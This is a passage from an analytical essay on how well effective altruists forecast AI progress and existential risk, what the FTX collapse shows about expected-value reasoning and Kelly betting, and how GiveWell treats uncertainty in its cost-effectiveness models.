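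Months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes's rule requires. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that supports their existing views, and do so more freely when they don't risk embarrassment soon. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

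In comments on the announcement, participants offered more mundane explanations for the failure to agree. One said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten the question. Another doubted that written comment threads could handle such complex topics and would have preferred calls. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. Many participants may therefore never have engaged with the best opposing arguments, which makes their failure to agree weaker evidence of stubbornness.

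The choice of participants may also have affected the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already worry about extinction are more likely to join that community and to spend months in a tournament about extinction. The experts' median may therefore not reflect what a typical specialist thinks, though this does not make their estimates wrong. Question wording may matter too. It had a very large effect on the public's estimates, but nobody has tested how much it affects experts' estimates.

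Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Their general outlook may have shaped all three estimates more than evidence about each danger did. The pattern could also be reasonable, since someone who thinks governments handle new dangers badly has good reason to worry about all three.

A later project brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Whatever the right figure is, at least one group's estimate was off by a factor of about 13 or more.

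A disagreement that large can change where a donor should give. Suppose that $1 billion of work would remove 1% of the risk from AI, that a catastrophe would kill everyone, and that the donor counts only the eight billion people now alive. Her $5,000 would then save 80 lives in expectation on the concerned group's figure but about half a life on the sceptics' figure, in which case bednets are the better choice. The sixfold gap between the tournament's medians for extinction would matter less. If the same $1 billion removed 1% of the total extinction risk, her $5,000 would save 24 lives in expectation on the experts' figure and four on the superforecasters', and both beat bednets. Neither project tested the assumption about how much risk $1 billion would remove.

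### What had happened by mid-2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. On these, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the third percentile of the tournament.

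However, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue. The questions favored these rules because many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, a donor who pays for an expert's forecast has reason to check that it is more accurate than extending the current trend.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but no evidence that it beat extrapolating the trend. Taking the median could not remove errors that most participants shared.

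There were two such errors, and they ran in opposite directions. Nearly everyone expected too little from AI.

| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
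| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the average Brier scores are 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. But the same advances in language models lay behind all of them, so they were not independent and are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

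Both groups expected too much from climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. The results therefore don't support a general rule that enthusiasts exaggerate or that cautious generalists forecast better. A donor who adjusted every expert forecast towards slower progress would have improved the climate estimates but made the AI ones worse.

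The organisers had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose long-term estimates to trust, but accurate participants were about as worried about extinction as inaccurate ones, with all the correlations close to zero. There were only 38 questions, so luck may still hide a real difference in skill. More questions will resolve in 2030, including one about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

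### AI forecasts since the tournament

In the most recent check, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the effective altruist career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts made in 2025, including his own, with what happened. Todd concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

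In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more than most forecasters expected, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematics problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems that its AI had found. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

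Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, progress had sped up in 2024 and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. This form of shrinkage was a reasonable response to limited evidence, though it contributed to his errors. Second, he assumed benchmark scores rise by equal steps. In the early stages, scores tend to multiply, so a model that has gone from 2% to 4% is more likely to reach 8% next than 6%.

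He did better on economic effects. He correctly expected little change in output or employment by now. He also predicted $225 billion of revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, which may prove too high. For three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the range he gave. The other two forecasts were much too low. This is weak evidence that his ranges were too narrow, because if each was meant to have an 80% chance of containing the answer, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time.

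People who expect AI to advance quickly have sometimes made very accurate forecasts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted what would happen by the end of 2025. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

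| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 matches a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
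| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The first row makes the forecasters look slightly more accurate than they were, since OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% around the time they answered. Even so, their median forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's later forecast for the end of 2026. They underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. Many seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold.

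The most aggressive AI forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research and rapidly become far more capable than people. Its team found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Todd cites a later estimate of 70% to 90%. But the scenario underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the leading company by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

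### Too low and too sure

Most of effective altruists' forecasts of AI progress were too low. This is evidence against the claim that they generally exaggerate the things they worry about, at least for AI capabilities, but a forecast that is too low can still be overconfident. For example, a forecaster who gives a 2.3% chance to something that happens three years later was too sure that it would not happen.

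Evidence about ranges is more direct. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021) looked at 16 questions with numerical answers. About half of the answers should have fallen inside the middle half of the forecasters' range, but only two did. If the questions had been independent, a well-calibrated group would do that badly about once in 480 attempts. Since all the questions were about AI, the true odds are less extreme, but the ranges were very probably too narrow. Both successes were predictions of how many papers researchers would publish on a topic, where extending a trend works well.

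In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini complained that many people held very confident opinions about where AI was going and would have been just as confident five years earlier. He invited readers to put numbers on their expectations instead. Someone certain that AI progress will stall and someone certain that it will explode are both overconfident.

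The past few years are also a poor basis for a general rule. Progress has been unusually fast, so anyone who expected less will look biased, and the same surprise affected all forecasts made over that period. If progress slowed sharply in 2027, forecasters who had corrected for their recent errors would probably predict too much progress. It is safer to widen the forecast range, mostly on the side where past forecasts have failed.

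### One parameter in the biological-anchors model

Open Philanthropy's best-known attempt to forecast AI with an explicit model was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then one of its researchers. To estimate when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, she estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and then worked out when somebody could afford it.

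Nobody knew how much computation was necessary, so Cotra based her estimates on several biological quantities, or anchors. A human brain performs roughly 10^24 operations while growing from birth to adulthood, and animal brains performed roughly 10^41 over the course of evolution. She gave each anchor a weight and combined the results into a probability for each year, with a median around 2050.

The date depends on how quickly the price of computation falls, how quickly spending on it grows, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra assumed that the computation needed would halve every two to three years. A simplified version of the model shows how much this halving time matters. Suppose affordable computation, adjusted for better algorithms, has to grow ten-billionfold from its 2020 level, while the price of computation halves every two and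 a half years and spending doubles every two.

| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | Years until the system is affordable | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 26 | 2046 |
| 1 year | 17 | 2037 |
| 8 months | 14 | 2034 |

Later research on language models suggested a halving time of well under two years, so an otherwise reasonable model probably gave too late a date. The choice of anchor matters even more. The evolutionary anchor is 17 powers of ten above the brain's, which alone moves the date by more than forty years under the slowest of the three halving times.

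The model's output was a wide spread of dates, which showed this uncertainty, but readers who remembered only "2050" missed it. Writing the assumptions down also made the mistake easier to find, because critics could replace one number and recalculate. It would have been harder to correct someone who only had a feeling that AI was about thirty years away.

In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. She attributed the change largely to further thought and discussion, and less to events. That is a legitimate reason to change one's mind, but it also shows how much the original figure depended on judgement. She came third out of 421 people in the survey of forecasts for 2025.

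### From capabilities to catastrophe

A forecaster can predict AI's abilities accurately and still be wrong about the probability of catastrophe, because that also depends on whether people would lose control of a system with those abilities and what would happen if they did.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that sufficiently powerful AI will exist by some date, a 10% chance that people will then lose control of it, and a 20% chance that this would kill everyone. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of extinction. If events show that the first figure should have been 100%, the estimate doubles to 2%. But if the second figure should also have been 1%, the estimate falls to 0.2%. Benchmarks provide evidence about the first figure but very little about the other two.

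The tournament's organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AI would match human abilities, or transform the economy, by 2070. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 rose more than fourfold, to about 1%. The AI experts had put it at 3% without any such assumption. This suggests that doubts about AI's progress explain part of the disagreement but leave a large part unexplained.

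Similarly, in the survey of forecasts for 2025, respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every job by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later. The respondents also didn't foresee the risks especially well. At the time, OpenAI rated its models for dangerous abilities on a scale from low to critical. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating for hacking would rise during 2025, 65% for acting independently and 30% for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge by.

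Faster AI progress than expected is still a reason to revise a risk estimate, but the size of the revision depends on the reasoning behind the estimate, which a single percentage doesn't show. A superforecaster who gave a low figure because they expected AI to remain weak this century should raise it. One who gave a low figure because people in remote places would be hard to kill, or because they trusted governments to respond in time, has less reason to.

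### When AI makes the forecasts

AI systems have themselves become good forecasters. In a 2023 Metaculus tournament, GPT-4's forecasts were not significantly different from giving every event a 50% chance. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that by October 2025, the median member of the public had fallen from second to 22nd place within a year on ForecastBench, which ranks human and AI forecasters together. AI systems had become competitive with people who forecast regularly, though skilled professionals were still ahead.

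Some earlier claims that AI matched human forecasters were less impressive than they seemed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that many test questions come from platforms where people have already posted forecasts, which a model may find and copy. Metaculus has dealt with this in its comparisons with professionals by hiding their forecasts from the AI systems.

Rankings can also reward gambling, according to the paper. Suppose dozens of questions about American politics in 2025 all depend on who wins the 2024 presidential election, which looks like an even contest. A forecaster who treats one candidate's victory as certain has a 50% chance of looking brilliant on nearly every question, while one who honestly spreads her probabilities will look mediocre whoever wins. The same caution applies to human forecasters' records on AI, where one underlying trend drives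 the answers to many questions.

Grant-makers mostly need to know what will happen if they fund a project, and how much of it would have happened anyway. As with GiveWell's lookbacks, a donor can't score forecasts about the projects she rejects, or see what would have happened without her money to the ones she funds. Nobody has yet shown that AI forecasters are as good at these conditional and causal questions as they are at predicting elections or prices.

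Researchers could test AI systems' forecasts of how much good a programme does by asking the systems to predict the results of randomised charity trials before anyone has seen them, as they asked officials to do for the charitable walking scheme. This would work only for programmes that researchers can try on some people and withhold from others, which rules out work to prevent human extinction.

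## What the FTX collapse and other cases show

Critics who think expected-value reasoning makes effective altruists reckless often point to Sam Bankman-Fried. He founded the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and the exchange FTX in 2019, and said he would give away most of his wealth. By 2022 he was the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects, according to 80,000 Hours. FTX filed for bankruptcy that November because it could not pay customers who wanted their money back.

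Ten months earlier, the economist Tyler Cowen had asked Bankman-Fried about risk. In the transcript, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), Bankman-Fried agrees that he is a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, someone who judges acts by the total happiness they produce. He feels "very strongly" that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare, ranking gambles by expected value however widely their outcomes vary. Cowen then describes a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asks whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing.

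Bankman-Fried raised two caveats before accepting the hypothetical. He said that a second Earth might not double the value if people would have settled it anyway, and that nobody could really know the offer was genuine. When Cowen suggested that playing repeatedly would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might end in "an enormously valuable existence."

He told Cowen that people who use numbers to describe the world know they are leaving out an enormous number of factors, but that using numbers is still very powerful.

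### The arithmetic of double or nothing

Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so a risk-neutral player always prefers one more round.

| Rounds played | Chance that anything survives | Earths if it does | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | about 0.12% (1 in 840) | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | about 1 in 700,000 | about a million | 1.49 |
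| 100 | less than 1 in 10^29 | about 10^30 | 7.2 |

A player who follows the rule never stops playing, and so will certainly lose everything. The game resembles the chain of trades that leads to fanaticism, but its odds are close to those of a coin toss.

Gamblers and investors can avoid ruin with a rule that John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs, published in 1956. If a bet either doubles or loses the stake, and the probability of winning is p, the rule is to stake a fraction 2p − 1 of current wealth, which is 2% for a 51% chance and 20% for a 60% chance. The stake shrinks after each loss, so the bettor never loses everything. The table shows the results of 100 bets, each with a 60% chance of winning, for someone who starts with $100.

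| Share of wealth staked each time | Median final wealth | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $450 | $724 |
| 20% (Kelly) | $749 | about $5,050 |
| 50% | $3 | about $1.4 million |
| 100% | $0 | about $8.3 billion |

The Kelly rule gives the highest median outcome, while staking everything on each bet gives the highest average, but only because there is a less than one in 10^22 chance of winning every bet.

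The rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, so it values doubling $1 million as much as doubling $1 billion. That is reasonable for someone spending money on themselves. An altruist may object that the second billion can buy as many bednets as the first, and that the children who sleep under them matter just as much. If every dollar does equal good, the altruist should maximise the last column. Caroline Ellison, who later ran Alameda, made this contrast half in jest on her blog in February 2021. She wrote that most people turn down double-or-nothing coin flips and high leverage because their utility is roughly logarithmic, but that her blog endorsed both.

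The altruist's objection is much weaker for a very large donor. Suppose the good done in a field rises with the logarithm of its total funding, because donors pay for the best projects first. If the field has $11 billion, the Kelly stake on an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning is $2.2 billion. A donor who holds $1 billion of that money can stake all of it. A donor who holds $10 billion, which is closer to Bankman-Fried's position, should stake less than a quarter, since losing everything would leave the field with only $1 billion.

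Overconfidence makes large stakes even more dangerous. Suppose a bettor thinks she has a 60% chance of winning each bet at even odds, but the true chance is 55%. If she stakes 20% of her money each time, $100 becomes a median of $99 after 100 bets. If the true chance is 50%, the median is $13. Many people who use the Kelly rule therefore stake only a fraction of the amount it gives.

In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Constantin asks which premise people should give up, such as the assumption that each dollar is equally useful or the practice of formalising decisions altogether. She wants to keep calculated risks, probabilities and ambitious goals. Giving up the assumption about dollars is enough to reject most real all-or-nothing bets with money. It does not answer Cowen, whose game doubles value rather than money, so a strictly risk-neutral person has to keep playing.

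### What the courts established

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. A judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. In *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, Parker (2026) explains why three appeal judges upheld the judgment. Bankman-Fried assured customers that their money was safe while he moved billions of dollars of it to Alameda and elsewhere. He used it to cover Alameda's losses and to pay for investments, political donations, property and a lavish lifestyle, and he falsified records to hide this. His co-founder Gary Wang testified that the two of them had written special privileges into FTX's code that gave Alameda a $65 billion line of credit. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried had told her to send a lender a false balance sheet.

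The details are less certain than the verdict because much of this evidence came from colleagues who had agreed to cooperate with prosecutors, and because appeal courts recount trial evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution.

Bankman-Fried testified that he thought Alameda could repay FTX's customers because its assets exceeded its liabilities by about $10 billion. On appeal, he argued that many of his investments had since become profitable or would have done so. Molly White, who writes a newsletter that follows the case, reports that he also claimed FTX had been solvent before, during and after its bankruptcy. The judges held that none of this mattered because he defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money, however sure he was that he could return it. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* reports that he has taken the case to the Supreme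 Court.

If Bankman-Fried's testimony was sincere, he badly underestimated the risk. Alameda's net assets had fallen from more than $40 billion in late 2021 to about $10 billion in June 2022, so the firm had just lost three times the cushion he was relying on. Alameda also held cryptocurrencies tied to FTX, which lost value as customers withdrew their money, so the cushion shrank just when he needed it. If his testimony was not sincere, the case is little evidence of how well he judged probabilities.

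The link between the fraud and expected-value reasoning is an inference. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, reprints the exchange about the two Earths. Because Bankman-Fried defended such a game, it is reasonable to suspect that he would also gamble with deposits. But the jury only had to find that he meant to deceive people and deprive them of their money, not that he had calculated any expected value. Spending customers' money on property and a lavish lifestyle also fits ordinary greed better than impartial calculation.

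### Was it a good bet?

Defenders reply that Bankman-Fried broke rules that the movement's leaders had endorsed. In *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before the collapse, MacAskill warned that naive calculations that justify a harmful act are almost never correct in practice.

They add that the fraud was a bad choice even by expected value. Suppose an altruist with $10 billion secretly uses $8 billion of customers' money for a venture that will earn $1 billion if it works. If it fails, he loses his fortune and the customers lose their deposits, $18 billion in all. With a 10% chance of failure, the expected result is a loss of $0.9 billion (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 18 = −0.9), before counting prison, lost grants to charities and damage to his associates' reputations.

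This reply is convincing if the chance of failure is 10%, but the venture breaks even at about 5% and appears to gain $0.6 billion at 2%. Someone who relies on the calculation alone can therefore justify the theft by being slightly too optimistic, and the person making the estimate is the one who wants the money. That is a reason to have a rule against such theft, as MacAskill did, but anyone who gives this reason concedes that people can't trust their own calculations in such cases.

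### What others thought beforehand

The public record of how leaders and grantees judged the risk consists mostly of praise rather than probability estimates. 80,000 Hours presented Bankman-Fried on its podcast as a positive example of ambitiously pursuing a high-impact career, and withdrew the endorsement on 17 November 2022, six days after the bankruptcy. Cowen introduced him as perhaps the world's leading practitioner of earning money to give it away. Stein assumes that those who vouched for Bankman-Fried made mistakes in good faith, but adds that negligence can also make people untrustworthy.

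We can't tell from grantees' praise how likely they thought the money was to disappear. A grantee who gave FTX a 10% chance of failing within a year would have had a good reason to keep reserves, while one who never considered the question was in effect treating the chance as zero. To plan their budgets, grantees needed only to predict that a young cryptocurrency company might fail, which was much easier than predicting this fraud.

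### The motivated-reasoning critique

A year before the collapse, Linch Zhang, a researcher at the effective altruist organisation Rethink Priorities, had warned that the movement's estimates might be skewed by motivated reasoning, which means looking harder for evidence that supports a welcome conclusion than for evidence against it. Zhang's main example was a consultant who had analysed the cost-effectiveness of a medical device for the company developing it. A decade later, the consultant saw that he had made almost every choice slightly in the device's favour. He had thought he was being objective, and the peer reviewers noticed nothing because each figure was reasonable. Small biases can multiply into a large one, as they did in Evidence Action's chlorine surveys.

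Selection can have the same effect even if everyone is honest. People who think an organisation does valuable work are more likely to join it and then write its impact assessments, which friends and shared funders may review. Zhang thought effective altruism was especially prone to this problem because its members have strong ideological reasons to favour certain answers and rarely get quick feedback. He had not followed global poverty work closely but expected the problem to be smaller there.

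If motivated reasoning is common, outside checks should usually lower an organisation's estimates of its own impact. Zhang gave several examples:

- 80,000 Hours had claimed credit for people's career changes. When Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy asked some of them more detailed questions, they described a significantly smaller role for the organisation.
- Giving What We Can assumed that 5% of its members would stop donating each year, which proved too optimistic.
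- Critics of Animal Charity Evaluators found that its errors mostly made animal charities look better.
- The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, paid for a study of lab-grown meat that was much more positive than an earlier one funded by Open Philanthropy.
- An outside reviewer gave a lower estimate for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which plans for global food shortages, than the group's own.

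The ALLFED reviewer objected to how Zhang used this last example. He had called his own evaluation "shallow", but Zhang described it as moderately rigorous, and the reviewer's lower estimate of the group's impact was still large. He also thought ALLFED was unusually transparent rather than unusually bad, and Zhang agreed. Criticism of this kind penalises openness, because a group that publishes an estimate of ten and has to correct it to five looks worse than one that publishes nothing, even if the second group's true figure is one. Zhang did not think giving up numbers would help, since it is even easier to mislead people without them.

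Other commenters offered counterexamples. One from Open Philanthropy said that whenever he examined a proposal to reduce risks from AI, he found it nearly as likely to do harm as good. Another recalled that the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking, had decided that its early teaching achieved little and had dropped much of it.

Zhang pointed out that the optimizer's curse produces the same pattern even in an honest organisation, which is a harder problem for the critique. Checking the rejected programmes as well is one way to tell the explanations apart. The curse inflates the estimates for chosen programmes, while motivated reasoning inflates the estimate for any programme the organisation is attached to, whether or not it is chosen. GiveWell's critics and reviewers have found large errors in both directions, which is some evidence against a strong bias there.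 Few other groups in the movement have published enough for anyone to run the same check.

Zhang admitted that his examples were not a fair sample and claimed only that they were consistent with widespread bias. A year later he added that he had treated effective altruists as a single group, although a small core makes most of the important decisions. He also said that he knew of no decision the critique had improved.

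### From uncertainty to policy

After FTX collapsed, Stein extended a nearly finished paper on decision theory to argue, in the *Georgetown Journal of Law & Public Policy*, that effective altruism's poor handling of uncertainty leads to bad policies. One such policy is investing aggressively now to give more later. If a fund earns 11.5% a year, waiting makes sense only if the good done by an immediate gift would grow more slowly than that. Stein thinks these donors overvalue the financial return, which they can see in an account, compared with the later benefits of a child's health and education. Rotary International, a traditional charity, also invests, but it takes little risk because its aim is to stay solvent. Donors who invest to maximise their giving take more risk because they need very high returns to justify the delay.

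He also objects that some people gamble with what belongs to others. A philanthropist may bet her own money aggressively, but betting the welfare of people close to poverty is a moral choice as well as a calculation.

Always putting consequences first also damages trust. Suppose an organisation raises money for health and education, then decides that research on artificial general intelligence would do more good. If it follows that rule, it will move the money and break its promise to donors. Donors who foresee this have less reason to give. Stein had hoped that the movement's habit of justifying donations in public would restrain rich donors, but concludes that this failed in FTX's case.

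Parts of Stein's argument go too far. He says that people who keep making high-risk investments will eventually lose their early winnings. That is true of anyone who stakes too much, but the Kelly table shows that someone with a real advantage can keep taking risks and usually grow richer. He also proposes ignoring sufficiently improbable outcomes, including extreme scenarios about advanced AI. But AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, far above any threshold that would exclude only extremely unlikely events. To dismiss the danger as too improbable, he would have to show that the experts' estimate is much too high.

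### How much one case can show

Bankman-Fried's case shows that public commitment to effective altruism is not enough to keep a donor honest. It also shows that a leading donor could defend a rule that leads to near-certain ruin and still keep the movement's support. Founders with no interest in philosophy also commit fraud, so the case can't show how often expected-value reasoning leads to fraud without a comparison with similar founders who reason differently.

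A made-up example shows how little one notorious case should change an estimate. Suppose 2% of wealthy founders outside the movement commit major fraud, and a critic thinks the rate inside it is equally likely to be 2% as well or, because of expected-value reasoning, 4%. If she picks one wealthy founder in the movement at random and he turns out to have committed major fraud, her confidence in the higher rate should rise from 50% to 67%. But if she learns only that at least one of fifty such founders did, it should rise to just 58%, because there was already a 64% chance of at least one case at the 2% rate.

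The outcome of a gamble is also weak evidence of whether it was wise. If Bankman-Fried's investments had risen sooner and he had quietly returned the money, the odds he accepted would have been just as bad, and few people would be discussing his case.

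## Proposed remedies and the evidence for them

Critics and defenders of expected-value models have proposed ranking options more cautiously, so that evaluators don't choose those with inflated estimates, and training people to give wide enough ranges for their estimates. They have also proposed limiting the influence of tiny probabilities and using several models to catch what one omits. Researchers have properly tested only the training and a few simple ways of combining or checking forecasts.

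### Ranking charities by a pessimistic estimate

Noah Haber's essay *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem* shared first place in GiveWell's 2022 contest for criticism of its work. By Haber's account, GiveWell funds a programme if its best guess of cost-effectiveness passes a threshold, however uncertain that guess is. Haber argues that this favours uncertain programmes, because a noisy estimate is more likely to pass by luck (the optimizer's curse).

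Haber recommends giving each input a range and running a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the cost-effectiveness and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of possible results. GiveWell would then rank programmes by a low point in that distribution, such as the 20th percentile, which the true figure has an 80% chance of exceeding.

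In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, published in December 2023, GiveWell staff give a campaign to distribute mosquito nets in Uganda a best guess of 18 times the value of cash, with a 50% chance that the true figure lies between 7 and 27. If the distribution is roughly log-normal, its 20th percentile is about 6. A better-understood programme with a best guess of 10 and a 50% chance of lying between 8 and 12 would have a 20th percentile of about 7.5, so Haber's rule would rank it above the nets. If the best guesses are right on average, a donor who followed the rule would do 44% less good than if she had funded the nets.

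GiveWell rejects the rule because its staff already discount weak evidence when they set the model's inputs. They count only 74% of the effect that trials found for vitamin A and 13% of the effect of deworming on income, but they count almost all of the effect of preventive malaria drugs because those trials are better. If a weak trial implies that a programme is worth 20 times as much as cash, staff might halve this to 10. If the remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 5, the 20th percentile is 5.8, and ranking by that figure would penalise the programme twice for the same weak trial.

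GiveWell could avoid the double correction by entering raw data, running the simulation and then shrinking the final result towards what is normal for that type of programme. It would prefer this to using a fixed percentile, but it thinks its staff can more easily judge whether a 10% rise in income is plausible than whether a whole programme could be 20 times as good as cash.

That is a good reply for inputs that staff have adjusted, but GiveWell found some that they had not. It had estimated mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide by averaging each country's test results, although in many countries these ranged from 0% to 100%. As a result, it cut the estimated benefit of nets by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. It also assumed that rotavirus caused 36% of young children's deaths from diarrhoea in one Nigerian state and only 2% in the Indian state of Bihar, although a trial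 in India had found that the vaccine cut severe gastroenteritis by 54%.

Haber's rule would not have fixed the error in Chad, because using a low percentile would have lowered Chad's estimate, when the sensible correction is to raise it towards those of its neighbours.

GiveWell doesn't expect ever to learn which approach is better, because nobody observes the true values it would need to compare with each model. Its lookbacks offer a partial check. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* sketches an explicit Bayesian adjustment and concludes that a low prior for GiveWell's top charities could mean giving less to New Incentives. GiveWell later nearly doubled its estimate of the deaths averted by its grant to that programme. One case can't settle the dispute, but here the more cautious method could have reduced funding for a programme that GiveWell had underestimated.

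A reader of Haber's essay objected that if true effects are heavy-tailed, the best programmes are so far ahead that noise will seldom hide them. Haber answered that the proposed rule depends heavily on the lower tail and very little on the upper one. It therefore protects well against Pascal's mugger, but it also excludes reasonable gambles. A research grant with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 90% chance of saving none has a 20th percentile of zero, so the rule ranks it below a grant that saves one life for certain.

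### What a range can reveal

GiveWell rejected Haber's ranking rule but agreed to publish more ranges. These ranges can show which inputs deserve more research. In the Ugandan example, staff put the yearly death rate from malaria among young children at 0.6%, with a middle range of 0.3% to 0.9%. They thought nets would prevent 51% of those deaths, with a range of 45% to 58%. Moving the death rate to the bottom of its range halves the estimated benefit, while doing the same for the nets' effect lowers it by only about an eighth. Better data on deaths would therefore be more useful than another trial of nets.

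GiveWell was slow to add ranges to its final estimates. An anonymous forum post, *Does GiveWell still plan to model the uncertainty of their…*, pointed out that GiveWell had made about $438 million of grants from January 2023 to June 2024, and that its website still seemed to have no analysis covering the uncertainty in every input. Alex Cohen of GiveWell replied that it hadn't added the promised ranges yet and should, but confirmed that it still did not plan to base decisions on the ranges. GiveWell's 2025 review of the Tanzanian pneumonia programme included a range.

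These ranges are only as reliable as the judgement behind them. If GiveWell's staff were as overprecise as the Harvard students whom Alpert and Raiffa tested, the middle range for the Ugandan nets should run from about 5 to 40 instead of 7 to 27.

A simulation also leaves analysts to decide how to combine different kinds of evidence. Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present, who won the contest jointly with Haber, reanalysed GiveWell's estimates for clean water. Researchers can count deaths in trials, but deaths are rare. They can also measure the fall in diarrhoea and infer how many deaths this prevents, but that requires more assumptions. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023) compares the results of the two methods for chlorine dispensers in Kenya.

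| Method | Estimated fall in child deaths |
|---|---|
| GiveWell: direct evidence of 6.1%, capped at the most that indirect evidence makes plausible | 5.6% |
| Romer and Romer Present: direct evidence of 8% and indirect evidence of 3.5%, weighted by precision | 4.6% |
| Romer and Romer Present's figures with GiveWell's capping method | 8% |

The weighted average gives the indirect evidence three-quarters of the weight because its stated uncertainty is smaller. The post's author found this counterintuitive, since only the direct evidence measures deaths. A model that omits some of its possible errors will look more precise than it is, so weighting by precision will give it too much weight.

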